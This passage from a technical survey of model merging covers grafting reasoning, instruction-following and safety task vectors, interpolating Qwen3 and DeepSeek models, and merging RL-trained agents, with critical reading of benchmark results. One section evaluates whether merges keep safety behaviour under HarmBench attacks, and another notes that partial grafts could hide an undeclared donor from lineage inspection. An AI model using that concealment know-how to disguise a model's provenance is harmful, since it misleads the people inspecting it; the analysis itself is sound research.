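NVIDIA's accounts of Nano's training differ. *Llama-Nemotron* describes the preference rounds as offline, meaning that NVIDIA collected the answers before training on them, and states that NVIDIA merged checkpoints only for the mid-sized model. The model card, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B v1*, lists online preference optimisation and RLOO, a form of RL, and describes the final weights as a merge of the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints. Both accounts limit this stage to chat, instruction following and control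 of the reasoning mode, so the conclusion about mathematics holds. But an inspector could not tell from these documents whether Nano had any online RL or whether its weights came from a merge.

Ultra would be a better donor for testing RL. NVIDIA ran GRPO on it for about 140,000 GPU-hours, starting from an SFT checkpoint that already reasoned well, so subtracting that checkpoint would isolate the RL change. NVIDIA had also removed some of Ultra's attention layers and merged some of its feed-forward layers to make it faster, so the recipient would need the same modified architecture.

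NVIDIA found in preliminary experiments that RL gave worse results than distillation on small models, which may explain why small donors with substantial reasoning RL are scarce. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a later paper on the same family, adds that developers can reuse a teacher's answers to train other models. A developer with DeepSeek-R1's solutions could therefore have trained Tülu 3 on them directly. The graft saved that training run, but it did not add a skill that only RL on a sibling could have supplied.

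### A reasoning vector for a Japanese model

*Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (Oguchi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar transfer between 32-billion-weight models. The donor pair was s1-32B and the Qwen model it came from. The recipient was EZO, a Qwen model with further instruction training on Japanese data. The developers of s1-32B used SFT on reasoning chains for 1,000 selected problems, so this donor had no RL step for reasoning either.

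They tested the models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, in English and in Japanese translation. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4 | 7 |
| s1-32B | 9 | 14 |
| EZO | 4 | 7 |
| EZO + half the vector | 7 | 13 |
| EZO + the full vector | 10 | 16 |

The graft more than doubled EZO's score in both languages, and larger values of α never did worse than smaller ones. But Oguchi and colleagues graded very leniently, counting a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a long chain of reasoning can contain the right one by accident. If the graft made EZO write longer responses, the extra length alone would have raised its score.

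The comparison with s1-32B is fairer because that model also reasons at length. The grafted model solved one more problem than s1-32B in Japanese and two more in English, but such small differences in a single run are no evidence that the recipient became better than the donor. It's more reasonable to conclude that the recipient reached about the donor's level. Oguchi and colleagues did not test whether EZO kept its other Japanese abilities, its instruction following or its safety behaviour.

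### Merging a reasoning model with a specialist

A developer may want to combine long reasoning with specialist knowledge in a field such as medicine. The simplest way is to add both task vectors to the common base, but the merged model can collapse, producing gibberish or failing at problems that both donors could solve. Junyao Yang led two papers on preventing this. Most of the experiments used the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, so here too the reasoning vectors come from SFT.

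Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RCP-Merging*, combined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, a medical model. They treated Qwen2.5-7B as the base of both.

Their method keeps the whole reasoning vector and filters the medical one. For each weight, it estimates how much the medical model depends on that weight and how much the medical change would harm reasoning. The harm estimate is large if the two models differ a lot at that weight and the reasoning loss is sensitive to it. The method keeps a medical change only if its benefit outweighs the harm on most of a small set of medical examples. (The printed formula gives the harm term the opposite sign, which would favour harmful changes, so this description follows the stated purpose.)

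| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 81.5 | 0.0 | 54.3 | 2.2 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Reasoning model | 86.7 | 56.7 | 76.6 | 29.8 | 38.0 | 30.2 |
| Both vectors added plainly | 63.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 2.8 | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| TIES | 40.6 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 1.3 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| RCP-Merging | 84.3 | 33.3 | 71.3 | 18.4 | 55.5 | 54.1 |

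Plain addition did worse than the medical model on both medical tests and solved no AIME problems. RCP-Merging slightly exceeded the medical model in medicine and kept most of the reasoning model's performance on easier mathematics and code. Its largest loss was on the hardest reasoning test, AIME, where it solved 10 problems, compared with 17 for the reasoning model. The merged model averaged 49.4% over all eight tests, compared with 51.2% for the reasoning model alone, so it is a compromise between its two donors.

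Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to count nonsensical outputs. The average rate was 82.3% for TIES and 14.3% for RCP-Merging, though RCP-Merging produced none on PubMedQA.

When a financial specialist replaced the medical one, RCP-Merging scored 82.0% on GSM8K and 59.2% on a finance test, where the specialist scored 58.7%. But most of the merges have the same programming scores as in the medical experiment, to the last printed digit. Such close matches are very unlikely with different specialists, so those scores need checking. The tests did not include instruction following or safety.

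### Whether safety training survives

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) made the specialist, a safety model, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety examples. The reasoning model was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

ReasonAny takes 5% of the weights from each donor, choosing those with the largest loss gradients in the safety model and those with the smallest in the reasoning model. It drops any weight that appears in both sets and adds the remaining changes to the base. The donors can't directly overwrite each other because they never change the same weight, but changes to different weights can still interfere through cross terms.

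Selecting small gradients for reasoning is odd, since a small gradient means that the model's loss barely responds to a small change in that weight. To support the choice, Yang and colleagues added only parts of the reasoning vector to Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the 10% of changes with the smallest gradients gave 83.2% on GSM8K, while adding those with the largest gradients made the model collapse. But a smaller low-gradient selection gave 70.8%, close to the 69.4% that the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scores in the RCP-Merging tests. Some of the difference between low-gradient and high-gradient changes may arise because the low-gradient changes do little damage, not because they contain the reasoning skill.

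HarmBench measures how often attempts to obtain harmful answers succeed, so lower rates are better.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | MMLU | Successful HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 69.4% | 13.3% | 71.7% | 8% |
| Reasoning model | 87.2% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 46% |
| Both vectors added plainly | 62.2% | 6.7% | 62.1% | 40% |
| DARE | 0.5% | 0.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| ReasonAny | 86.3% | 33.3% | 72.7% | 8% |

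Plain addition lost most of the safety training. The DARE merge can no longer write coherent answers, so the classifier finds nothing harmful in them and the merge gets a perfect safety score. A merged model's safety score means little without a test of its ordinary ability. ReasonAny matched the safety model on HarmBench and kept nearly all of the reasoning model's GSM8K score, but the number of AIME problems solved fell from 18 to 10. When Yang and colleagues turned off the selection of safety weights, the rate of successful attacks rose to 18%.

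ReasonAny's results are the best evidence here that safety behaviour can survive a reasoning merge, but the paper contains signs of copying errors. Its medical experiment repeats many of the safety experiment's scores to two decimal places, even though it used a different specialist model. For example, the TIES merge scores 0.83% on GSM8K and 2.60% on a harder mathematics test in both experiments. ReasonAny's result on another safety test is 1.19 in the main comparison but 0.84 in the ablation, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Someone should rerun these merges before a developer relies on the method to preserve safety training.

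### Why the plain merges collapsed

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to methods that treat the largest changes as the most important. A specialist's large changes can then overwrite smaller ones that reasoning depends on. TIES is especially prone to this problem because it trims small changes.

But the donor pair may also be at fault. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAIN-Merging* that DeepSeek trained its 7-billion-weight Qwen distillation from Qwen2.5-Math, not ordinary Qwen2.5. Subtracting ordinary Qwen2.5 therefore gives a "reasoning vector" that also contains Qwen's extra mathematical pre-training. Yu and colleagues had found that DARE fails on changes as large as continued pre-training can make.

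The results for larger models fit this explanation. ReasonAny's tests include perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is and becomes very high for gibberish. In the 7-billion-weight safety merges, perplexity was about 2,400 for TIES and 506,000 for DARE, compared with 31 for the reasoning model. At 14 billion weights, where the DeepSeek distillation does descend from ordinary Qwen2.5, it was below 7 for both methods. Larger models may also tolerate merging better, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wrong base caused the collapse.

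The settings also matter. Yang's two papers each report a TIES merge of the same medical model, reasoning model and base, made with the same software, but one merge scored 40.6% on GSM8K and the other 0.83%. Huang and colleagues merged the mismatched reasoning model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using TIES and DARE, and neither merge collapsed. The merges that failed might therefore have worked with a different base or scaling factor. The plain graft into Tülu 3 had a correct donor pair and needed no special protection.

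### Adding instruction following to a reasoning model

RAIN-Merging starts from the reasoning model and adds instruction training to it. In the main experiment, the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the vector is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct minus Qwen2.5-7B.

Huang and colleagues found that the strongest directions of the reasoning and instruction vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a similarity below 0.1. Even so, plain addition left 6.4% of outputs without the marker that closes the model's reasoning before its answer. Without that marker, the reasoning runs into the answer, which can break an instruction about length or format even if the content is right.

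RAIN-Merging prevents this in two steps. First, it uses 150 reasoning examples to record the inputs each layer receives at the markers, and removes whatever part of the instruction vector would change the layer's response to them. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, which are always 1 and 0 at the markers, and the instruction vector changes their weights by 0.2 and 0.5. The method removes the 0.2 change and keeps the 0.5 change, which has no effect at the markers but still has one elsewhere. Second, it scales the vector separately in each part of the network, making it stronger in attention heads that focus on the instructions. All of the merged model's outputs included the closing marker.

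| Model | IFEval | Average of four instruction tests | Mathematics | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 70.43 | 52.92 | 47.27 | 29.80 |
| Reasoning model | 55.45 | 44.12 | 64.75 | 44.44 |
| Plain addition | 60.44 | 45.96 | 64.22 | 42.93 |
| RAIN-Merging | 63.22 | 48.11 | 68.75 | 54.55 |

The method recovered about 45% of the reasoning model's shortfall in instruction following, compared with 21% for plain addition. Scores on mathematics and GPQA also improved, even though the Instruct model was much worse at both. Huang and colleagues suggest that better instruction following improves the chain of reasoning. The IFEval gain is the least convincing because the 365 examples used to set the scaling came from IFEval prompts, but the average score on the other three instruction tests also rose.

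The method also worked for the Llama distillation and for Qwen models with 1.5, 14 and 32 billion weights. The average gain in instruction following ranged from 0.9 points in the largest model, which was already close to its Instruct counterpart, to 3.2 points in the 14-billion-weight model. In the 7-billion-weight model, success rose from 22.0% to 25.0% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 26.6% to 29.4% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These gains are small, but they suggest the merge did not damage multi-step behaviour. Huang and colleagues did not report a safety test in these experiments.

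Starting from the reasoning model seems to avoid the large losses of the Nemotron graft, but part of the difference is in the strength of each vector. If both models have the same base and both vectors have full strength, adding reasoning to the Instruct model gives the same weights as adding instruction training to the reasoning model. In that case, no one can tell from the finished weights which model the developer treated as the recipient.

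## Blending a reasoning model with its sibling in varying proportions

A full-strength graft can show that a skill moves, but not how much of the donor the recipient needs. Interpolation helps here because the experimenter chooses the donor's share, λ, and can test any value from 0 to 1. A blend of two whole models is also a kind of graft, since it adds a fraction of the difference between the two models to one of them:

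(1 − λ) · θ(recipient) + λ · θ(donor) = θ(recipient) + λ · [θ(donor) − θ(recipient)]

### DeepSeek R1T Chimera

In *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues at TNG, a German software consultancy, blended DeepSeek-R1 with V3-0324, a March 2025 update of DeepSeek's general chat model, V3. Each model has 671 billion weights, and the researchers believe theirs was the first successful merge at this scale.

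Both parents are mixture-of-experts models, like the larger of the two Cantonese grafts. In most layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so only about 37 billion weights are active for each token. These layers also have the usual attention block and a shared expert that processes every token.

The weights are stored in 91,991 blocks, or tensors, and the merge treats each tensor separately. If a tensor W is on the list to be merged and differs enough between the parents, the new model gets a weighted average:

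W(new) = λ₁ · W(V3-0324) + λ₂ · W(R1), where λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

The merge keeps the V3-0324 version of a tensor unless the tensor is on a chosen list and the root-mean-square difference between the two models' versions exceeds a threshold, δ. Klagges and colleagues tried two lists, one with every tensor and one with only those of the routed experts.

Every blend the researchers tested worked. General ability, measured as the average of scores on AIME 2024 and MT-Bench, a chat test graded by another language model, tended to rise smoothly with R1's share. R1 puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, which V3-0324 does not produce, and the use of this format changed abruptly. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with the opening marker, blends with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced the closing one, while blends with less generally did not. Answer length also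 rose steeply near an equal mix, though less so when only the experts were merged.

Raising δ in an equal blend suggested that the skill is stored in R1's routed experts. As δ increased, the shared experts and then the attention tensors reverted to their V3-0324 values, and ability stayed about the same. It began to fall only when the blend also lost many of R1's routed experts. Klagges and colleagues therefore built the final model, R1T Chimera, with all the routed experts from R1 (λ₂ = 1) and everything else, including the router, from V3-0324.

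The paper reports that the Chimera performs at about R1's level with about 40% fewer output tokens. It plots the model's scores on AIME 2024, MT-Bench and BigCodeBench, a programming test, and acknowledges that this set of benchmarks is not comprehensive. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and MT-Bench, a chat test, may not distinguish two strong models well, so the Chimera could be worse than R1 at hard reasoning without these scores showing it. TNG Technology Consulting's model card, *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025), dates the release to 27 April 2025. The Chimera proved usable in practice, and by late May one hosting platform was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day with it.

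Taking only R1's routed experts still means taking about 97% of the model's weights. By DeepSeek's published layer sizes, each routed expert has about 44 million weights, so 256 experts in each of 58 layers have about 654 billion. The remaining 3% matters more than its size suggests, because it processes every token and accounts for almost half of the weights active at any time. The reverse swap, with R1's attention and shared experts around V3-0324's routed experts, would have been a useful control. If that model had reasoned poorly, there would be a much stronger case that the routed experts carry R1's reasoning ability.

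TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes a later version that blends three parents: V3-0324, R1 and R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. TNG, which developed the model, claims that R1T2 is about 20% faster than R1 and scores significantly higher on GPQA Diamond and AIME, though not quite as high as R1-0528. It also lists consistent use of the reasoning markers as a major improvement, which implies that the first Chimera used them less reliably.

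### How much RL the Chimera inherited

SemiAnalysis, citing DeepSeek's model card, says R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1 learned to reason largely through RL. Klagges and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the part that taught it mathematics and code used rewards from checking its answers. The Chimera is therefore better evidence about RL than the Nemotron graft, whose donor learned mathematics by distillation.

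The experiment still doesn't isolate the RL step. R1's training alternated SFT and RL, so a tensor copied from the finished model contains the effects of both. V3-0324 is not a clean comparison either, because its training may well have included RL too. Klagges and colleagues describe it as an improved V3 with better coding and tool use, but don't explain how DeepSeek trained it. The experiment does show that most of an RL-trained model can work with a sibling's attention layers and router. A sharper test would use R1's checkpoints from just before and just after an RL stage, and transfer only the change that RL made to the experts.

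### Where reasoning appears in Qwen3

Alibaba publishes separate Instruct and Thinking versions of some Qwen3 models, which makes them convenient to blend. Wu, Yang and colleagues blended the two 4-billion-weight versions in varying proportions in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (2025). The accuracy figures are averages over 64 attempts per question on AIME 2025 and eight on the other tests. The last two columns are for AIME 2025.

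| Thinking model's share | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Answers with closing marker | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 41.3% | 83.5% | 0% | 15,097 |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 48.9% | 79.7% | 0% | 16,794 |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 61.3% | 70.2% | 1.4% | 12,448 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 59.6% | 11,189 |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 66.2% | 85.9% | 100% | 12,681 |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 66.2% | 86.9% | 99.9% | 17,574 |
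| 1 | 80.4% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 99.9% | 22,813 |

Wu and colleagues divide this range into three stages. Below a share of 0.4, the closing marker almost never appears, but the model solves more problems at least once in 64 attempts (90.0% at 0.4, versus 76.7% for Instruct). From 0.4 to 0.6, the marker appears in nearly all answers and the model becomes more reliable, so average accuracy on AIME rises by 15 points while the proportion of problems solved at least once stays the same. Above 0.6, answers get longer and the gains shrink. This last description fits GPQA better than AIME, where accuracy rose another 9.5 points between 0.6 and 0.8.

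Wu and colleagues describe the blends in the first stage as answering directly, without explicit reasoning, but they count reasoning by its closing marker and so miss reasoning that lacks one. At a share of 0.4, only 4% of GPQA answers contained the marker, yet the average answer had grown from 570 tokens to 5,634, and accuracy had already risen by 20.0 points of its total 24.5-point gain. In one of the paper's printed examples, the 0.4 blend works through the question at length, as the Thinking model does, and then produces a marker meant for tool calls in place of the closing one.

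This would also explain the dip in IFEval, since reasoning that continues into the answer can break the instructions, as in the RAIN-Merging experiments. The score recovered once the marker returned, at a share of 0.6.

A gradual change inside the network can produce a sudden switch. Suppose the model has to choose between the closing marker and one other token, and the marker's score minus the other token's rises steadily from −20 at λ = 0 to +20 at λ = 1. The probability of choosing the marker is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is that difference. It is about 2% at λ = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.6. These scores are invented, but they produce nearly the same pattern as the measurements, and a larger range of scores would make the switch sharper.

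Measurements inside the model support this explanation. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, blended the same two models and recorded activations at the opening marker on 50 mathematics problems. The activations moved along their main direction of variation almost linearly with λ (correlation 0.974). They attribute this smooth path to linear mode connectivity, but their evidence is a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models' weights, which is unsurprising in close siblings.

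The share at which a blend starts reasoning also depends on the question, even for one pair of models. At a share of 0.5, Yang and colleagues found reasoning in 83% of the blend's answers on GSM8K and 50% on AIME 2024. When they repeated the sweep with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures at 0.5 were 71% on GSM8K and 0% on AIME 2024.

The threshold also varies between pairs of models. In Qwen3's 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, Wu and colleagues found closing markers in 0% of AIME 2025 responses at a share of 0.5, 48% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8. In a blend of Llama 3.1 Instruct with DeepSeek's Llama distillation, the threshold fell somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. The Chimera's threshold of 0.504 therefore describes V3-0324 and R1, and there's no reason to expect the same value in other pairs.

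The 0.4 blend, which includes 40% of the weight difference between the two models, produces almost no reasoning markers, so an inspector who searched for them would miss a large contribution from the donor model. The blend's accuracy on hard questions and the length of its answers would be better clues.

### Which parts of the network carry the skill

Wu and colleagues also blended only some parts of the 4-billion-weight model, at a share of 0.8, and kept the Instruct weights for the rest. The table gives results on AIME 2025.

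| Parts blended | Accuracy | Answers with closing marker |
|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 46.6% | 0% |
| First third of the layers | 42.5% | 0% |
| Middle third | 54.7% | 10.6% |
| Last third | 51.4% | 31.2% |
| First two thirds | 59.1% | 48.1% |
| Last two thirds | 69.5% | 100% |
| All layers | 80.5% | 99.9% |
| All layers, feed-forward blocks only | 71.5% | 99.9% |

The last row agrees with the Chimera result, since routed experts are feed-forward blocks. In both experiments, the feed-forward weights were enough to transfer the donor's style of reasoning. By contrast, when only the attention blocks were blended, just 0.7% of answers contained the closing marker.

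But leaving out attention lowered the Qwen blend's accuracy by 9 points. If the same holds for larger models, the Chimera should have lost accuracy too, and its small benchmark set may have been too coarse to show the loss. Blending only some of the layers also gave much lower accuracy than blending all of them. Even blending the last two thirds, which completely restored the marker, gave only about two thirds of the full blend's accuracy gain.

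The score also depends on the recipient model. When Wu and colleagues replaced Instruct with the Qwen3 base model, a blend with the same 0.8 share scored 67.7% on AIME 2025. With the earlier Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning, the blend scored 81.9%. By their measure of distance, Instruct and Thinking are closer to each other than either is to the base, so the two probably share some post-training. Blending them is therefore an easier case than transferring skills between models that share only a base. Because Alibaba's post-training isn't broken down by stage, the sweep can't show how much of the transferred ability came from RL.

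### Merging to shorten reasoning

Most researchers who blend these models want shorter answers. The idea goes back to Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Wu and colleagues report that its developers averaged the weights of a model that reasons at length and one that answers briefly, an interpolation with a share of 0.5. Klagges and colleagues add that the same developers got more efficient answers by training with a penalty on length.

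In the Qwen3 sweep by Yang and colleagues, a fixed blend with a Thinking share of 0.7 averaged 89.9% over five mathematics tests, using 27% fewer tokens than the Thinking model, which averaged 88.2%. They also chose the share separately for each question, using more of the Thinking model when the question seemed harder. This raised the average to 91.6% and the token reduction to 29%, but it requires different weights for different questions.

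Other methods from 2026 vary the share within the network instead:

- Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, takes less from the reasoning model in layers where its changes are large and the output is sensitive to them. The 7-billion-weight merge scored 90.2% on MATH-500, compared with 84.0% for an earlier layer-wise method.
- Zhong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *QA-Merging*, find the layers where the two parents' activations differ most and tune the blend there, using questions labelled by whether long or short reasoning suits them. At 1.5 billion weights, the merged model was more accurate than its reasoning parent, with answers 70% shorter.
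- Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, report a 1.5-billion-weight merge that averaged 48.8% on six mathematics tests, compared with 47.3% for the reasoning parent. Its answers were 60% shorter, although the abstract claims reductions of up to 93.1%.

Xia and Yu's group both rank layers by almost the same quantity, an estimate of curvature times the squared size of the change, but Xia gives the highest-ranked layers less of the reasoning model, while Yu's group gives them more. Both report beating the same earlier method. They can't both be right about why their merges work, unless the choice of layers matters less than the overall amount of blending. Their scores aren't comparable, because the two papers report different results for the same reasoning parent.

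All three methods used DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained with SFT, as the reasoning parent. Their results show that a scaled-down weight change from SFT can keep most of a reasoning skill, but they provide no direct evidence about a weight change from RL.

### Fine-tuning a reasoning model and merging it back

Blending can also restore a model's reasoning after further training. Most fine-tuning data contains questions and finished answers with no reasoning in between, so a reasoning model trained on it may stop reasoning. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a reasoning model on such data for a new task, then interpolate between the original model and the fine-tuned one. They set the fine-tuned model's share, α, to the largest value at which the blend still reasons on every question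 in a small calibration set. The search needs no correct answers or reward, and it takes little compute because a model that has stopped reasoning closes its reasoning within the first few tokens.

Four models were tested on programming in Rust and on summarising text. Two had learned to reason by distillation. The other two, Olmo3 and Apriel, had been through RL with automatically checked answers.

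| Model | Rust score: original | Fine-tuned | Merged | Answers with reasoning: fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B (distilled) | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 63.5% | 100% |
| Olmo3 7B (RL) | 46.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Apriel 15B (RL) | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 33.1% | 100% |

The merge also restored abilities unrelated to the new task. Fine-tuning on Rust lowered OpenThinker's average on three general tests from 45.4 to 32.9, and merging brought it back to 46.0. Across both tasks and all four models, the merged models always scored higher than the originals on the target task, but their general scores fell by an average of 0.7 points.

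Olmo3 adds little to this evidence because it never stopped reasoning. Its merged scores are also identical to its fine-tuned ones, so the search apparently selected α = 1, which leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. Apriel is therefore the only test of whether merging can restore reasoning in an RL-trained model. Merging did restore it on both tasks, and the merged model reasoned in 98.9% of its summarisation answers.

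To check whether the reasoning text alone explained the recovery, Feng and colleagues forced the fine-tuned models to write some before answering. They all still scored below the originals on the general tests, so the blend must have restored more than the habit of starting to reason. Stopping the fine-tuning as soon as reasoning began to disappear also worked badly, because reasoning usually collapsed before the model had learned much of the new task.

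Adapting a model this way cost between $1.07 and $9.17. A 100-step RL run for Rust cost $26 on average and raised scores by 1.3 points, compared with 5.6 for the merge, though a longer or better-tuned run might do more. In preliminary experiments on mathematical proofs, the merge produced no significant improvement. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) uses interpolation to carry newly distilled task skills back into a thinking model.

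The fine-tuned model here was trained directly from the original, so the two are more closely related than most sibling models. But the order of training stages becomes flexible for developers, who can run SFT after RL without destroying the skill if they keep the RL checkpoint and can blend it back in.

### Partial grafts and mixed parentage

A partial graft can still work. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 blend needed 80% of the weight difference to match the Thinking model on AIME and 60% to match it on GPQA. The Chimera left out R1's attention layers. A developer could therefore use only part of an undeclared donor's task vector, choosing a share that keeps most of the ability while removing the most visible signs of the donor's style.

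One model can also hold tensors from two parents. The Chimera takes all its attention tensors unchanged from V3-0324 and all its routed experts unchanged from R1, so a lineage test could point to either parent depending on which tensors it reads. A declared recipe that listed only V3-0324 would be wrong about the routed experts, which make up 97% of the weights.

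## Merging agents trained separately by reinforcement learning

Merges of RL-trained agents give more direct evidence about RL than the reasoning transfers do, because most donors in those transfers learned partly or wholly by SFT. The specialist agents start from one checkpoint and each learns a different kind of task by RL, so each task vector is mostly or entirely the change made by RL. Merging the agents combines several such changes in the same weights, whereas PaST's tool-use graft added one to siblings trained only with SFT.

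### Signal dilution

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged three public agents that separate groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CURE writes code and the tests that check it, ToolRL chooses and calls software tools, and MemAgent answers questions about very long documents. They counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. By this measure, training had changed 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, 46.2% of the tool agent's and 54.3% of the memory agent's. These shares depend on the cut-off, because a short run or a low learning rate could leave many real changes too small to count.

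Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes were to weights that neither of the other agents changed, compared with 40.8% of the tool agent's and 47.5% of the memory agent's. If each agent had picked its weights at random, the figures would have been about 25%, 44% and 52%. So the tool and memory agents' changes overlapped with the other agents' changes only a little more than chance would produce, while the coding agent's overlapped much more.

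Plain averaging adds the three task vectors and divides by three. If only the tool agent changed a weight, the other two contribute zeros and the change shrinks to a third of its size. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), avoids it by dividing only by the number of agents that changed the weight:

1. For each agent, mark every weight that changed by more than the cut-off.
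2. For each weight, count how many agents changed it.
3. If no agent changed the weight, keep the base value. If one did, add its full change. If two or three did, add the average of their changes.

A variant, RAM+, also enlarges the unique changes to compensate for averaging, which shrinks the shared ones. It multiplies them by 1 + 0.1 × ρ, where ρ is the ratio of the agent's shared changes to its unique changes, capped at 2. The factors are 1.20 for the coding agent, about 1.15 for the tool agent and 1.11 for the memory agent. The following changes are invented.

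| | Coding agent | Tool agent | Memory agent | Plain average | RAM | RAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0 | +0.030 | 0 | +0.010 | +0.030 | +0.034 |
| Weight 2 | 0 | +0.030 | +0.010 | +0.013 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| Weight 3 | +0.020 | +0.030 | −0.020 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 |

The RAM+ formula assumes that every changed weight matters about equally. It also has few unique changes to act on in the coding agent, where they cover only about 0.2% of the model's weights.

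To test for dilution, Yuan and colleagues added only one agent's unique changes to the base model. Performance rose substantially in that agent's own domain and barely fell in the others. When they cut the same changes to a third, performance in the agent's domain dropped sharply.

Their merges of two agents are further evidence. On eight tests of tool use and memory, task arithmetic averaged 74.2 when it merged only the tool and memory agents, and 66.4 when it also included the coding agent. The coding agent changed only 3.2% of the weights, so direct conflicts are unlikely to have caused such a large drop, but a smaller scaling factor for a merge of three would explain it. RAM scored 76.7 with two agents and 76.3 with three.

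Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*. They used RL to train five specialists from each of two Qwen3 models, one each for mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use. On eight benchmarks, the 4-billion-weight base model averaged 57.0, and the specialists, each tested on its own domain, averaged 63.9. The merged model scored only 58.7 with a plain average of the five task vectors, but 63.7 with their sum scaled by α = 0.6. At 8 billion weights, the base scored 42.0, the specialists 53.8, the plain average 43.9 and the scaled sum 53.7.

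Averaging five task vectors is the same as adding them with α = 0.2, so the two merges differ only in scale. The average kept between a sixth and a quarter of the specialists' gain, and the merge with the larger α kept nearly all of it. Averaging therefore dilutes each specialist's change, but a larger scaling factor can largely correct this. If N task vectors are orthogonal, their average contains each one at 1/N of its strength, whether or not the changes are sparse. *ISO* (2026) proposes a merging rule based on this idea, choosing the coefficients so that the merged change has each specialist's full strength along that specialist's own direction.

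Too large a factor also lengthens responses. In the 8-billion-weight model, which can answer with or without long reasoning, raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the average response from 2,042 tokens to 7,334. At 1.0, about 66% of responses contained a reasoning trace, even though the prompt had switched reasoning off. Wu and colleagues chose 0.6 to limit this effect, but the merged model still wrote longer answers than the specialists at that setting, so some of its accuracy may come from the extra length.

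The same experiments suggest that RL changes are redundant enough to tolerate at least moderate deletion, which DARE depends on. Yuan and colleagues argue that RL changes are too sparse and too important to delete at random, but DARE with task arithmetic was the strongest of the older methods in their own comparison. Wu and colleagues deleted a fifth of each full-parameter specialist's changes without reducing average performance.

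### Whether a merge can beat its specialists

On twelve tests of coding, tool use and memory, the base model averaged 48.70. Merging the specialist agents with task arithmetic raised the average to 58.28, with DARE to 63.33, with RAM to 64.82 and with RAM+ to 66.55. The best single agent, MemAgent, averaged 57.77, but it was not specially trained for two of the three domains. Scoring each specialist only on its own four tests is a fairer comparison and gives an average of 64.43. RAM roughly equals that and RAM+ exceeds it by 2.1 points, which is the basis for the claim that the merged model outperforms the specialists.

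About half of the RAM+ lead comes from a single tool-use test, whose questions are drawn from real users' requests and require several calls to different functions. RAM+ scored 70.83% on it and ToolRL 58.33%. Every score on this test is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that it has 24 questions, of which RAM+ would have answered 17 correctly and ToolRL 14. An appendix lists RAM+ at 66.67% on the same test, which would be 16 correct answers. The largest gain on a memory test, from 77.34% to 82.03%, is consistent with six more correct answers out of 128.

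The coding result has a different weakness. RAM+ scored 40.23% on LiveBench coding problems, ahead of the coding agent's 37.70%, but the memory agent scored 39.25% without specialising in coding. ToolRL also beat the base model's 28.35%. RL on almost anything seems to have helped on this test, perhaps by teaching the model to finish its answers properly, so a merged model can beat the coding agent there without combining specialist skills.

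Yuan and colleagues also used these same tests to choose the strength of the RAM+ enlargement, picking 0.1 from five values. The other non-zero values gave average scores between 65.35 and 65.83. They searched for the best settings of the older methods too, so this doesn't make the comparison between methods unfair, but it may favour the merged models over the specialists, which were not tuned in this way.

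The appendix reports a broader set of tests, with 16 scores for coding and 13 each for tool use and memory. The specialist leads in all three domains.

| Average score | Coding | Tool use | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.08 | 66.34 | 50.06 |
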